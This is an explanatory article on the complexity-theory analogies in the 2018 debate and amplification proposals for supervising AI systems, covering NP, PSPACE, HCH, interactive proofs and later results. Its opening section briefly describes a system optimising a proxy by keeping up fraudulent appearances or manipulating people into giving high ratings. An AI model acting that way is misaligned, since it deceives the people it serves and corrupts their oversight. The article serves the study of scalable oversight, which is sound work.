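# Complexity classes in the 2018 debate and amplification papers: NP, PSPACE and HCH

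## What did the 2018 papers propose, and what do P, NP and PSPACE mean?

Debate and amplification are two methods for training AI systems on tasks that their human supervisors can neither perform nor check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published the main papers on both in 2018. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018) describes a contest between two AI systems in front of a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, October 2018) describes how a person could train a system with help from copies of that system. The debate paper also compares kinds of supervision to complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. In this comparison, a judge who looks at one answer can handle problems in the class NP, while a judge of a perfectly played debate can handle problems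 in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is much larger.

Both methods start from the difficulty of supplying a training signal, which determines what a machine-learning system is rewarded for. In the board game Go, a program can count the score. For many other tasks, a human supplies the signal by demonstrating the task or rating attempts at it. Most people can tell whether a simulated robot did a backflip, for example, even though few could steer it through one. Demonstrations and ratings both fail on tasks that Christiano and colleagues call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these jobs, or take in enough of what the system sees to judge whether it is doing them well. Several years of economic growth might eventually show whether a policy worked, but that is far too slow for the system to learn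 from. Developers therefore tend to use a proxy that is easy to measure, and a system that pursues a proxy hard enough can do damage. If the proxy for social benefit is how satisfied users say they are, the system may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

Irving and colleagues suggest that a second system could help the human by pointing out flaws in an answer. But a flaw may be hard to judge, and the objection may itself be flawed. In debate, the two systems keep responding to each other until the human has enough information to decide.

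### The debate game

The simplest version has two AI systems, which the paper calls agents, and five steps:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the transcript (the full record of the statements) and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent plays to maximise its chance of winning.

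"AI safety via debate" gives the example of deciding where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip after each statement, and the debate continues until one agent can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows one line of argument through a tree of possible arguments that is far too large for a human to read, without listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali. An agent that abandons its line of argument, for instance by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses.

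One line of argument can represent the whole tree only under optimal play, where each debater uses the best possible strategy against the best possible opponent. An optimal debater would have made a stronger reply if one existed, so the arguments that are made tell the user something about all those that are not. In practice, developers would approximate optimal play through self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in Go and chess. After training, the user can stop at step 2 and take the answer. The paper bases the usefulness of debate on its central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It treats whether the claim holds in any particular setting as a question for experiment.

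### Amplification and HCH

Amplification tackles the same difficulty by breaking questions up. A human expert works with several copies of the system in training. The expert poses a subquestion and a copy of the system answers it, and they repeat this a set number of times before the expert answers the original question. The system then learns to predict this team's answers. At first the system answers at random, so the expert can deal only with questions that need no help. Once the system has learned to copy those simple answers, the expert can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which the system learns in turn. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the system ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. In their experiments, a hand-written algorithm took the expert's place on five toy tasks, including finding the distance between two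 points in a network. The system learned from tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked answers. These results are good evidence that the training loop can be stable, but they don't show whether people can break up the questions they care about. Christiano and colleagues see the main conceptual difference from debate as being that an independent copy of the system answers the subquestions, rather than a debater with a side to defend.

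HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised process behind amplification. Christiano defined it in January 2016. Imagine a person with a question-answering machine that answers each question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person can then consult a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody could build this, but Christiano offered it as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement. He doubted that the versions one could build, in which a learned model predicts the person's answers, would be as capable as the underlying model. Later writers worked out complexity classes for HCH, which depend on how much information the copies may pass to one another.

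### The complexity classes

Complexity theory deals mostly with decision problems. A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible input. For example, "is this number prime?" is a decision problem, and "is 91 prime?" is one of its questions. Theorists study how the work grows as the input gets longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. If that power is the square, an input of length 100 takes at most 10,000 steps. An algorithm whose steps double with each added symbol would need about 10³⁰ steps for the same input.

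P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. For example, a computer can quickly alphabetize even a very long list of names, so the question "is this name among the first hundred?" is in P.

NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have a short witness, meaning a text of polynomial length that lets a polynomial-time algorithm confirm the yes. One example is deciding whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, where the grid can be any size because the theory concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem. Finding a solution may take a long search, but checking a filled-in grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and blocks, so the filled-in grid is a witness. The definition doesn't require a witness for a no answer, and nobody knows a short way to prove that a large Sudoku has no solution. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the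 Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300, but a computer can confirm that a given group qualifies by looking up 44,850 pairs.

Some questions nest one search inside another. One example is whether adding at most k numbers to a part-filled Sudoku could leave it with exactly one solution. A yes answer means that there is a set of additions, together with a solution, such that every other way of filling the remaining cells breaks a rule. This question puts a "there is" and a "for all" in front of a quick check. The polynomial hierarchy, or PH, consists of the classes obtained by putting any fixed number of such alternating steps in front of a polynomial-time check. P has no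 such steps, and NP has a single "there is".

PSPACE is the class of decision problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The standard example is deciding whether the player to move in a Go position wins if both sides play perfectly, on a board of any size and with a polynomial limit on the number of moves. A computer can try every line of play in turn and reuse its memory after each, so it needs little more memory than a single game takes up, even though the number of lines is exponential. No one knows a short witness for the answer. The record of one won game isn't enough, because the loser may have blundered.

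EXP and NEXP are the counterparts of P and NP that allow exponential time, up to 2 raised to a polynomial in the input's length. Chess on boards of any size, with no limit on the length of a game, is in EXP because exponential time is enough to tabulate every position. One problem in NEXP is deciding whether three colours are enough for a map with exponentially many countries, where the input is a short rule that determines which countries touch. The witness is a complete colouring, which is exponentially long.

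Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP

The symbol ⊆ leaves open whether two neighbouring classes are equal.

### The claim of 2018

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and give the AI systems unlimited computing power, which leaves supervision as the only constraint. If the judge answers questions itself and a model learns to copy the answers, the setup corresponds to P, and they compare it to supervised learning. In direct judging, the judge sees a single system's answer and its support, with no opponent or further rounds. This corresponds to NP because the system searches for a witness and the judge checks it, and they compare it to reinforcement learning with a single agent. A debate with a fixed number of rounds corresponds to a level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each added round moves it up one level. If the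 number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE. According to the abstract, "debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE given polynomial time judges", whereas "direct judging answers only NP questions".

The theorem in the body of the paper is narrower. For any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves that problem. Because the judge can depend on the problem, the theorem does not guarantee that a single judge, let alone a particular person, would work for all of PSPACE.

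"AI safety via debate" warns that "these complexity class arguments are analogies only". Its authors do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They use the comparison to argue that supervision need not be the bottleneck, because in theory the limits would come from the capacity of the models and developers' ability to train them. They think only extensive testing can settle whether debate works with human judges.

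### Which classes are known to differ

The claim that direct judging can answer only NP questions depends on the unproved conjecture that NP and PSPACE are different. If they were equal, every yes answer in PSPACE would have a short witness, including the answer to who wins a long game of Go. A judge could then learn as much from one system's answer as from a debate. The theorem about debate would still hold, but the claimed gap between debate and direct judging would disappear.

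Mathematicians have proved few of these classes different. They have proved that P differs from EXP, by an argument that goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in the 1960s. An exponential-time machine has enough time to simulate any polynomial-time machine on that machine's own code and then give the opposite answer, so no polynomial-time machine can agree with it on every input. *A negative answer to the final question in "Les petits cailloux"* (2026) extends this argument to more general machines. A related theorem separates NP from NEXP. Because P differs from EXP, at least one of the inclusions between them is strict, but nobody has proved which. P versus NP, NP versus PSPACE and PSPACE versus EXP are all open.

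Konstantin Kakaes still described P versus NP as an open question in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* on 3 December 2026. The date matters because AI systems had been settling old questions in this field that autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, but Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being settled. Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the prototypical hard problem in NP, requires exponential time. The new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial, and Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI, hours apart, proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of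 P ≠ NP that concerns circuits built from addition and multiplication. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called this the most important complexity result of the year so far, but said it gave no technique for separating the traditional classes.

NP versus PSPACE also appears to be open. A proof that the two differ would also prove that P differs from PSPACE, which *A Bisimulation-Invariance-Based Approach to the Separation of Polynomial Complexity Classes* (2026) treated as unproved in January. In late November, Fortnow saw no technique for that kind of separation. A proof that NP equals PSPACE would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to NP, and it is hard to see how VP ≠ VNP could have been the result of the year if such a proof had appeared.

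No one has proved that P ≠ NP, but Scott Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), put his confidence in it at 96%, after lowering it from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis fell. Even a proof that P = NP would not settle whether debate is more powerful than direct judging. The entire polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P, so debates with a fixed number of rounds would add nothing to what a polynomial-time judge could work out alone. But PSPACE might still be larger than P, in which case debates of polynomial length would keep their advantage.

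## Why does judging one answer stop at NP while debate reaches PSPACE?

Irving and colleagues present their comparison in a table where each row allows the AI systems more statements before the judge decides. They write q for the question and H for the judge, a polynomial-time algorithm that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all".

| Statements | The answer is yes if | Complexity class | Training method |
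|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| n (fixed) | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | games with a variable number of rounds |

When a debate has no statements, the model only copies the judge's own answers. Given enough data and capacity, it can copy any polynomial-time judge, but it can outperform the judge only by smoothing out unsystematic errors.

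When the system makes only one statement, x, that statement is a witness, such as the filled-in Sudoku grid. The system may search for x far longer than the judge could, and training rewards the system when the judge accepts x.

In the row with two statements, Alice has an opponent, Bob. Alice chooses x to make the judge output 1, then Bob sees x and chooses y to make the judge output 0. The answer is yes if some x makes the judge output 1 whatever y Bob chooses. In the holiday example, suppose the judge can tell which of two destinations is better but has no time to go through them all. Alice wins if she names the best destination, because Bob can't name a better one. If she names any other, he can, and he wins. Problems of this form make up Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

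A third statement lets Alice point out a flaw in Bob's objection, a fourth lets Bob reply, and so on down the table.

### Supporting a "no"

Direct judging has trouble confirming a "no" answer, because NP requires a witness only for a "yes". Suppose someone asks a system whether a large Sudoku has a solution, and the system returns none. The judge cannot tell whether the puzzle is impossible, the search was poor, or the system withheld a solution. The judge can conclude "no" only by trusting that the system searched as well as possible and would have shown any solution it found.

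In the blog post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger counts a training method as reaching a class if a human can set it up so that an optimal model answers every question in that class correctly. The human need not be able to verify the answers. Debate reaches only NP if we count just what a polynomial-time human can verify without relying on optimal play, because a transcript shows one line of argument and the loser may have missed a better reply. A transcript that would convince the judge however badly the loser played is an NP witness. The step from NP to PSPACE therefore depends entirely on optimal play.

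Under optimal play, a debate is symmetric between yes and no. If it is false that Alice has an x that survives every y, then for every x Bob has a y that defeats it. The same holds for any number of rounds, so one of the two debaters can always force a win. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to show that its definition of a debate is consistent. PSPACE has a matching symmetry, called closure under complement. Reversing the answers to a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem, because a computer that finds an answer in polynomial memory can swap yes and no at the end. Nobody knows whether the same is true of NP. The reversed NP problems, in which the no answers have short witnesses, form a class called co-NP.

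When the number of rounds is fixed, it matters who speaks first. In the table, Alice always defends yes and always opens. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead lets one debater propose either answer and argue for it first. This works only for problems that are in a given level of the hierarchy and stay in it when yes and no are swapped. At the first level, these are the problems in both NP and co-NP. One example is whether a number has a factor between 1 and some limit. To support a yes, the proposer names the factor. To support a no, the proposer lists all the prime factors, and the judge checks that they are prime, multiply to the number and are all above the limit. With polynomially many rounds, the restriction disappears and the debates cover exactly PSPACE.

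### Why debate reaches all of PSPACE

The proof of Irving and colleagues' PSPACE theorem (Theorem 1) is two sentences long because it relies on a textbook theorem about quantified Boolean formulas. A Boolean formula joins variables that are either 0 or 1 with "and", "or" and "not". A quantified Boolean formula also puts ∃ or ∀ before each variable.

Any such formula can serve as the rules of a game. Alice claims that the formula is true and Bob that it is false. Going from left to right, Alice sets each variable marked ∃ and Bob sets each variable marked ∀. The judge then puts the values into the formula. Take this true formula:

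∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y ≠ z)

Alice sets x to 1, which satisfies the first bracket whatever Bob does. Bob sets y, and Alice sets z to the opposite value, which satisfies the second bracket. If Alice had set x to 0, Bob could have set y to 0 and won, even though the formula is true.

Now change the order of the moves and keep the judge's check the same:

∃z ∀y ∃x: (x or y) and (y ≠ z)

Alice has to set z before Bob sets y. Bob can always win by copying her value, which makes the second bracket false whatever value she gives x, so the formula is false.

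It remains to show that every PSPACE problem can be turned into such a game. Suppose a computer solves the problem with m bits of memory, where m is polynomial in the length of the question and includes the record of where the computer is in its program. A snapshot of the computer at one moment then takes m bits, and there are 2^m possible snapshots. A computer that returns to an earlier snapshot will loop forever, so a computation that finishes must do so within 2^m steps. To keep things simple, suppose that the computer clears its memory when it finishes and then stays as it is, so that every yes ends in the same final snapshot. Alice claims that the computer gets from the starting snapshot to the yes snapshot in 2^m steps. The debate goes as follows:

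1. Alice states the snapshot at the halfway point.
2. Bob chooses which half of the computation to dispute.
3. They repeat this on the half Bob chose. After m rounds, a single step is left.
4. The judge checks whether the program really leads from one snapshot to the next in that step.

If the answer is yes, Alice gives the true snapshot every time. Both halves are then correct, so it doesn't matter which one Bob disputes. If the answer is no, at least one half must be wrong, because two correct halves would make the whole claim correct. Bob picks a wrong half in each round and ends with a wrong step, which the judge can see. Each round adds m bits from Alice and one bit from Bob, so the transcript has m(m + 1) bits, which is polynomial. Alice's statements are the ∃ steps of the formula in the last row of the table, Bob's choices are the ∀ steps, and the final check is H.

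The same idea explains why a debate can be much shorter than the argument it settles. Irving and colleagues note that a long chain of reasoning becomes a short debate if one side states the conclusion of the first half and the other side chooses which half to discuss. They also apply this to simulations, where two debaters can settle the state of a physical process after exponentially many steps if the process is deterministic and its state has a short enough description.

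### Why debate goes no further

Theorem 1 shows that debate reaches at least PSPACE. Proving that it reaches no further requires showing that a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any debate of polynomial length.

As with Go, the computer can try every line of play in turn and reuse its memory, running the judge's algorithm at the end of each line to find the winner. Alice can force a win from her own turn if at least one of her possible statements leads to a win for her, and from Bob's turn only if all of his do. The computer needs to store only the current line of play and, for each statement in it, whether the speaker has already found a winning choice. A debate of 100 one-bit statements has 2^100 possible transcripts, or about 10³⁰, but given enough time the computer can evaluate it with about 200 bits plus the judge's memory.

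If two perfect debaters can settle a problem for a polynomial-time judge in polynomially many steps, the problem is in PSPACE. Making the debaters more intelligent cannot change this limit, because its proof already allows them unlimited computing power, but changing the rules can. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the earlier answers. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), this extends debate to NEXP.

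### Counting the primes below 32

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving method with the number of primes below 2^n. A judge can quickly test whether one number is prime, but cannot test 2^n of them. Take n = 5, so that the numbers run from 0 to 31. There are 11 primes among them: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31. Suppose that Alice says there are 12. She must then say how many of her 12 lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. One possible game runs like this:

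| Halving | Range | Alice's count for each half | True count | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–31 | 6 + 6 | 6 + 5 | 16–31 |
| 2 | 16–31 | 3 + 3 | 3 + 2 | 24–31 |
| 3 | 24–31 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 2 | 24–27 |
| 4 | 24–27 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 24–25 |
| 5 | 24–25 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 25 |

Alice now claims that 25 is prime. The judge sees that 25 is 5 × 5, so Bob wins. However Alice had divided her 12 primes, one of her two counts would have been wrong in every round. If she had said 11 and given the true count for each half, Bob would have lost.

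The debate took five rounds, while checking every number would have taken 32 tests. For numbers of 100 bits, the debate takes 100 rounds and the full check about 10³⁰ tests. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 bits. The judge does 100 additions and one primality test, but Bob must know which half is wrong in every round, and the theorem assumes he has the computing power to find out.

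Prime counting belongs to #P, the class of problems that ask how many witnesses exist. Irving and colleagues write #P ⊊ PSPACE, which means that #P is strictly smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved this. Theorists have proved that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for #P, a black box that answers counting questions in one step, can solve only problems in PSPACE. Such algorithms can solve every problem in P, so a proof that they can't solve every problem in PSPACE would also show that P differs from PSPACE, which is an open question. The revised version of the debate paper, dated 22 October 2018, still has the strict sign. The mistake doesn't affect the example, which needs only the fact that counting can be done in polynomial memory.

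### One AI system and a judge who flips coins

The NP limit in the table comes from letting the AI system make only one statement. A judge who questions a single untrusted system over many rounds, and chooses some of the questions at random, can also reach PSPACE.

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier that the answer is yes. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) gives the usual definition. If the answer is yes, the prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 2/3. If the answer is no, the verifier accepts with probability below 1/3, whatever the prover does. Repeating the conversation makes errors as rare as one likes. The verifier's coin flips are essential. Without them, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. That text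 would be an ordinary witness, so the class would be NP again.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the method with the problem of showing that two networks are different, rather than the same network with its nodes relabelled. In 1992 nobody knew of a short witness for this. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

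In 1989, Lance Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan proved that every problem in co-NP has an interactive proof. Earlier in the 1980s, Fortnow and Michael Sipser had conjectured that some do not. Adi Shamir then extended the result to all of PSPACE. The class of problems with interactive proofs is called IP, so theorists write the theorem as IP = PSPACE.

Suppose Bob is removed from the prime-counting game and the judge picks a half at random in each round. Alice's false claim concerns only the number 25, and the judge has a 1 in 32 chance of reaching it. With 100-bit numbers, the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁰. An interactive proof avoids this problem by turning the question into algebra, so that a lie about one value becomes a lie about almost all values.

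Consider, for example, how many settings of x and y make "x or y" true. The expression x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false, so the answer is the sum of this expression over the four settings, which is 3. All arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Suppose the prover claims the answer is 4.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, as a formula in x. The true formula is x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. To support a total of 4, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 2x + 1.
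2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 7. The false formula gives 15 and the true one gives 8. The two formulas agree only at x = 0, so the verifier had just one chance in 101 of picking a value that hides the lie.
3. The prover now has to defend 15 as the sum over y when x is 7. The verifier asks for the expression as a formula in y. The true formula is 7 − 6y, which leads to a sum of 8, so the prover has to lie again and sends 7 + y.
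4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 10. The verifier works out x + y − xy for x = 7 and y = 3, gets −11 and rejects the claim.

This prover had at most about a 2 in 101 chance of success, and a larger modulus would lower that chance. With n variables the conversation takes n rounds, and the verifier still evaluates the original expression only once. Shamir's proof adds steps to handle alternating ∃ and ∀.

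### What changes when the judge is an oracle

At the end of the example, the verifier worked out x + y − xy for x = 7 and y = 3. "7 or 3" means nothing in logic, where the variables can only be 0 or 1, but the verifier could put any numbers into the formula. Nobody has such a formula for human judgement. We can ask a person whether a particular contract clause is fair, but we can't ask about a point between or beyond the possible clauses.

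Theorists model this situation with an oracle. The prover and the verifier can both ask it questions, but neither can see how it works. A theorem relativises if it stays true no matter which oracle everyone is given. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Chang and colleagues proved that if the oracle's answers are random, IP is smaller than PSPACE with probability 1.

In their proof, an oracle approves or rejects each of the 2^n texts of n bits, and the verifier must decide whether the number of approved texts is odd. The verifier has time to look up only a tiny share of the texts. Suppose the number is odd and the verifier accepts with a probability above 2/3. There will almost always be some text that the verifier looks up with a probability of at most 1/3. If the oracle changed its verdict on that text, the number would become even. But the prover could carry on exactly as before, and the verifier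 would still accept with a probability above 1/3, which the definition of an interactive proof does not allow.

Two debaters can settle this question by repeatedly halving the set of texts. In each round, Alice states how many texts the oracle approves in each half, and Bob disputes one of the counts. After n rounds, one text is left, and the judge asks the oracle about it. The game is the same as prime counting, except that the oracle's verdict replaces the primality test.

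The general proof of Theorem 1 still works with an oracle for the same reason. The judge checks one step of a computation, and if the computer consulted the oracle in that step, the judge asks the oracle the same question. The converse also still holds, because the computer that searches through the game can consult the oracle too. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), gives the corresponding result for quantified formulas that contain questions to an oracle. He also warns that the class PSPACE depends on whether those questions count towards the memory limit. If they do not, a computer could ask exponentially long questions, which no polynomial-time judge could read. The debate result therefore needs questions of polynomial length, which is a reasonable condition when the oracle stands for a person who reads short texts.

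Fortnow argues against drawing conclusions about ordinary complexity classes from random oracles, and IP = PSPACE is a good example of why. In the debate literature, however, the oracle represents the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras argue that training on human intent depends on black-box access to human judgements, so the main theorems on interactive proofs no longer apply. They argue that competition between provers restores efficient verification. This is the best theoretical reason for using two AI systems instead of one.

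Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, look for ways to keep a single prover. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. Their prover runs in polynomial time and their verifier must be much faster, so their results are not about PSPACE. Others had already proved that no such method works for every computation with an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi show that one does work if the computation is robust, meaning its result doesn't change when a small fraction of the oracle's answers do. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. They suggest that tasks based on human judgement ought to be robust because people make mistakes, and that asking several people the same question could help.

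Robustness is a hard condition to satisfy, though. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, all of which must be sound, and three people judge each passage by majority vote. Changing two of the 3,000 answers can change the result, so the computation is robust only to error rates below one in 1,500. Catching errors at that rate takes roughly 1,500 spot checks, which is more work than having one person read all 1,000 passages. In a debate, Bob would point to the unsound passage and the judge would read only that one.

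Chen and colleagues also show that a single question to the oracle is enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a point like x = 7 and y = 3 generally depends on every entry in the database. If the entries were human judgements, someone would have to collect all of them before the verifier could ask its one question.

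### Earlier results on alternation and debate

The mathematics behind Theorem 1 comes from *Alternation* (1981), in which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer defined a machine that alternates between ∃ and ∀ choices. They proved that in polynomial time such a machine can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. If Alice makes the ∃ choices and Bob the ∀ choices, the machine is a debate. They also proved that an alternating machine with polynomial memory and no time limit reaches EXP, as with chess when games can be any length. Debate therefore reaches PSPACE and not EXP partly because its length is limited to a polynomial.

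Complexity theorists were already using the word "debate" in the 1990s. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues studied a verifier who listens to one player arguing for yes and another arguing for no. They proved that the verifier can handle all of PSPACE while reading only a constant number of bits of the debate, chosen with a few coin flips. They wanted to show that some functions are as hard to approximate as to compute exactly. In a later paper, *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, they replaced one of the debaters with a player who moves at random, which brings the game close to an interactive proof. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker reduced the length of the debates to only slightly more than the size of the circuits that define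 the original debate.

The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues considers how much a judge must read if the judge does not flip coins. Suppose the judge's decision procedure is a circuit of about a million logic gates. After the debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts this record or points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate, plus its output and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. In general, the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, and no method can do better when the answer depends on every bit of the question. The judge never reads most of the debate and relies on Bob to point out any error.

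## Which complexity class does amplification reach?

Irving and colleagues came across debate while trying to understand amplification. Near the end of their paper, they match each method to a different definition of PSPACE. Debate corresponds to games of polynomial length, and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth, where answering a question means first answering smaller questions, and so on for a polynomial number of levels. They conclude that the two methods should have similar capabilities, "at least in theory", but do not write out a proof for amplification.

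Christiano and colleagues don't name a complexity class in the amplification paper. They speak only of approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the human expert. Evan Hubinger worked out classes for HCH, the idealised form of that team, in two blog posts in July 2020. In the first, he showed that weak HCH, in which every question and answer has polynomial length, reaches PSPACE. In the second, six days later, he showed that it reaches EXP. The two results don't conflict, because each is only a lower bound. The exact class depends on how deep the recursion may go.

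As with debate, the proofs replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm. When a person in the team consults a copy, that counts as one step, however much work the copy does. The polynomial limits are all set by the length of the original question. If people could write messages slightly longer than the ones they received, messages far down a long chain could reach any length, and the upper limits below would fail.

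### Recursion of polynomial depth

Amplification of polynomial depth can solve every problem in PSPACE by repeated halving. Suppose, as before, that a snapshot of a computer takes m bits and that the computer finishes within 2^m steps. Someone asks a person which snapshot the computer will reach 2^m steps after a given one. The person does the following:

1. They ask a copy which snapshot the computer reaches after half of the steps.
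2. They ask another copy which snapshot it reaches if it starts from there and runs for the other half.
3. They pass on the second copy's answer.

Each copy does the same with half as many steps. After m levels, each copy has only one step to work out, which it does by applying the program's rules. No copy has to read or write more than a few snapshots.

One of the toy tasks in the amplification paper has the same structure. Christiano and colleagues trained a model to find where an item ends up after a shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. The hand-written algorithm splits a question about 2k shuffles into two successive questions about k shuffles each, so five levels of halving replace 63 look-ups in a row.

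Recursion of polynomial depth can solve only problems in PSPACE, for the same reason as debate. A computer can explore the tree of questions one branch at a time, storing only the people on the current path and the answers each has received so far. If the tree has 100 levels, and each person asks two questions and needs 10,000 bits for notes, it contains more than 10³⁰ people, but the computer needs to store little more than a million bits at any time.

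Amplification and debate use such a tree differently, as counting primes shows. In amplification, a person who wants the number of primes below 32 asks one copy about 0–15 and another about 16–31, then adds the two counts. Each copy splits its range the same way, until 32 people test one number each. The tree has 63 people, and the answer depends on all of them. In debate, the judge sees only one path from the top of the tree to a single number, and Bob's choices determine which path.

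### Recursion of any depth

Christiano's definition of HCH has no limit on depth. If messages must still have polynomial length, the class is EXP.

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that sits on one cell. In each step, a rule determines what the machine writes in that cell, which internal state it enters and whether the head moves one cell left or right. A machine that runs for exponential time can fill exponentially many cells, so nobody in weak HCH could write down a snapshot of it. But a person can ask what one cell contains at one step. That question is short even if the machine runs for 2^100 steps, because the number of a step then has at most 31 digits.

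Take a machine that decides whether a row of 1s has even length. Its state is "even" or "odd", depending on how many 1s the head has passed. When the head is on a 1, the machine switches state and moves right. When it reaches a blank cell, it writes "yes" or "no" and stops. With two 1s, the tape changes like this:

| Step | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, head (even) | 1 | blank | blank |
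| 1 | 1 | 1, head (odd) | blank | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | blank, head (even) | blank |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | yes, head (stopped) | blank |

Suppose a person has to say what cell 2 contains at step 3. The person asks three copies about cells 1, 2 and 3 at step 2. From their answers, the person learns that the head was on cell 2, the cell was blank and the state was "even", so the machine must have written "yes". Cells further away can't matter, because the head moves at most one cell per step. The copies ask about step 1 in the same way, and the questions continue back to step 0, where the input gives the answer.

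The same method works for every problem in EXP. A person calculates an upper bound on the machine's running time and asks what the answer cell contains after that many steps. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger's second post, gives essentially this proof, except that he locates cells by their distance from the head.

The tree of questions is now much larger than the computation, but the people in it ask many of the same questions. Three steps back, they ask 27 questions about only 7 cells. All the copies are identical, so the same question always gets the same answer, and a computer can collect the answers in one table. If messages have at most m bits, there are fewer than 2^(m+1) possible questions. The computer goes through the table repeatedly, filling in every answer that depends only on answers it already has. Each pass fills at least one more entry until none remain, so this takes exponential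 time. Weak HCH therefore solves exactly the problems in EXP. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's result on alternating machines with polynomial memory and no time limit uses the same mathematics.

With unlimited depth, weak HCH can solve problems that the polynomial-time human cannot solve alone, because P provably differs from EXP. The same claim about debate is still a conjecture.

But EXP requires a team much more than exponentially large. If everyone asks three questions for 2^100 levels, the tree has about 3^(2^100) people at the bottom. An exponentially large team, like the one in the amplification paper, stays within PSPACE if its messages are short, however deep the tree is, because two debaters could settle what the team would answer. Alice picks a question whose branch contains between a third and two-thirds of the team, and states its answer. Bob either disputes that answer, or accepts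 it and disputes what the rest of the team would conclude from it. Either way, the disputed part of the team shrinks by at least a third. If the team has 10³⁰ people who each ask at most two questions, fewer than 200 rounds leave a single person, whose reasoning the judge can check. The match that Irving and colleagues proposed between debate and amplification is therefore exact for teams of exponential size.

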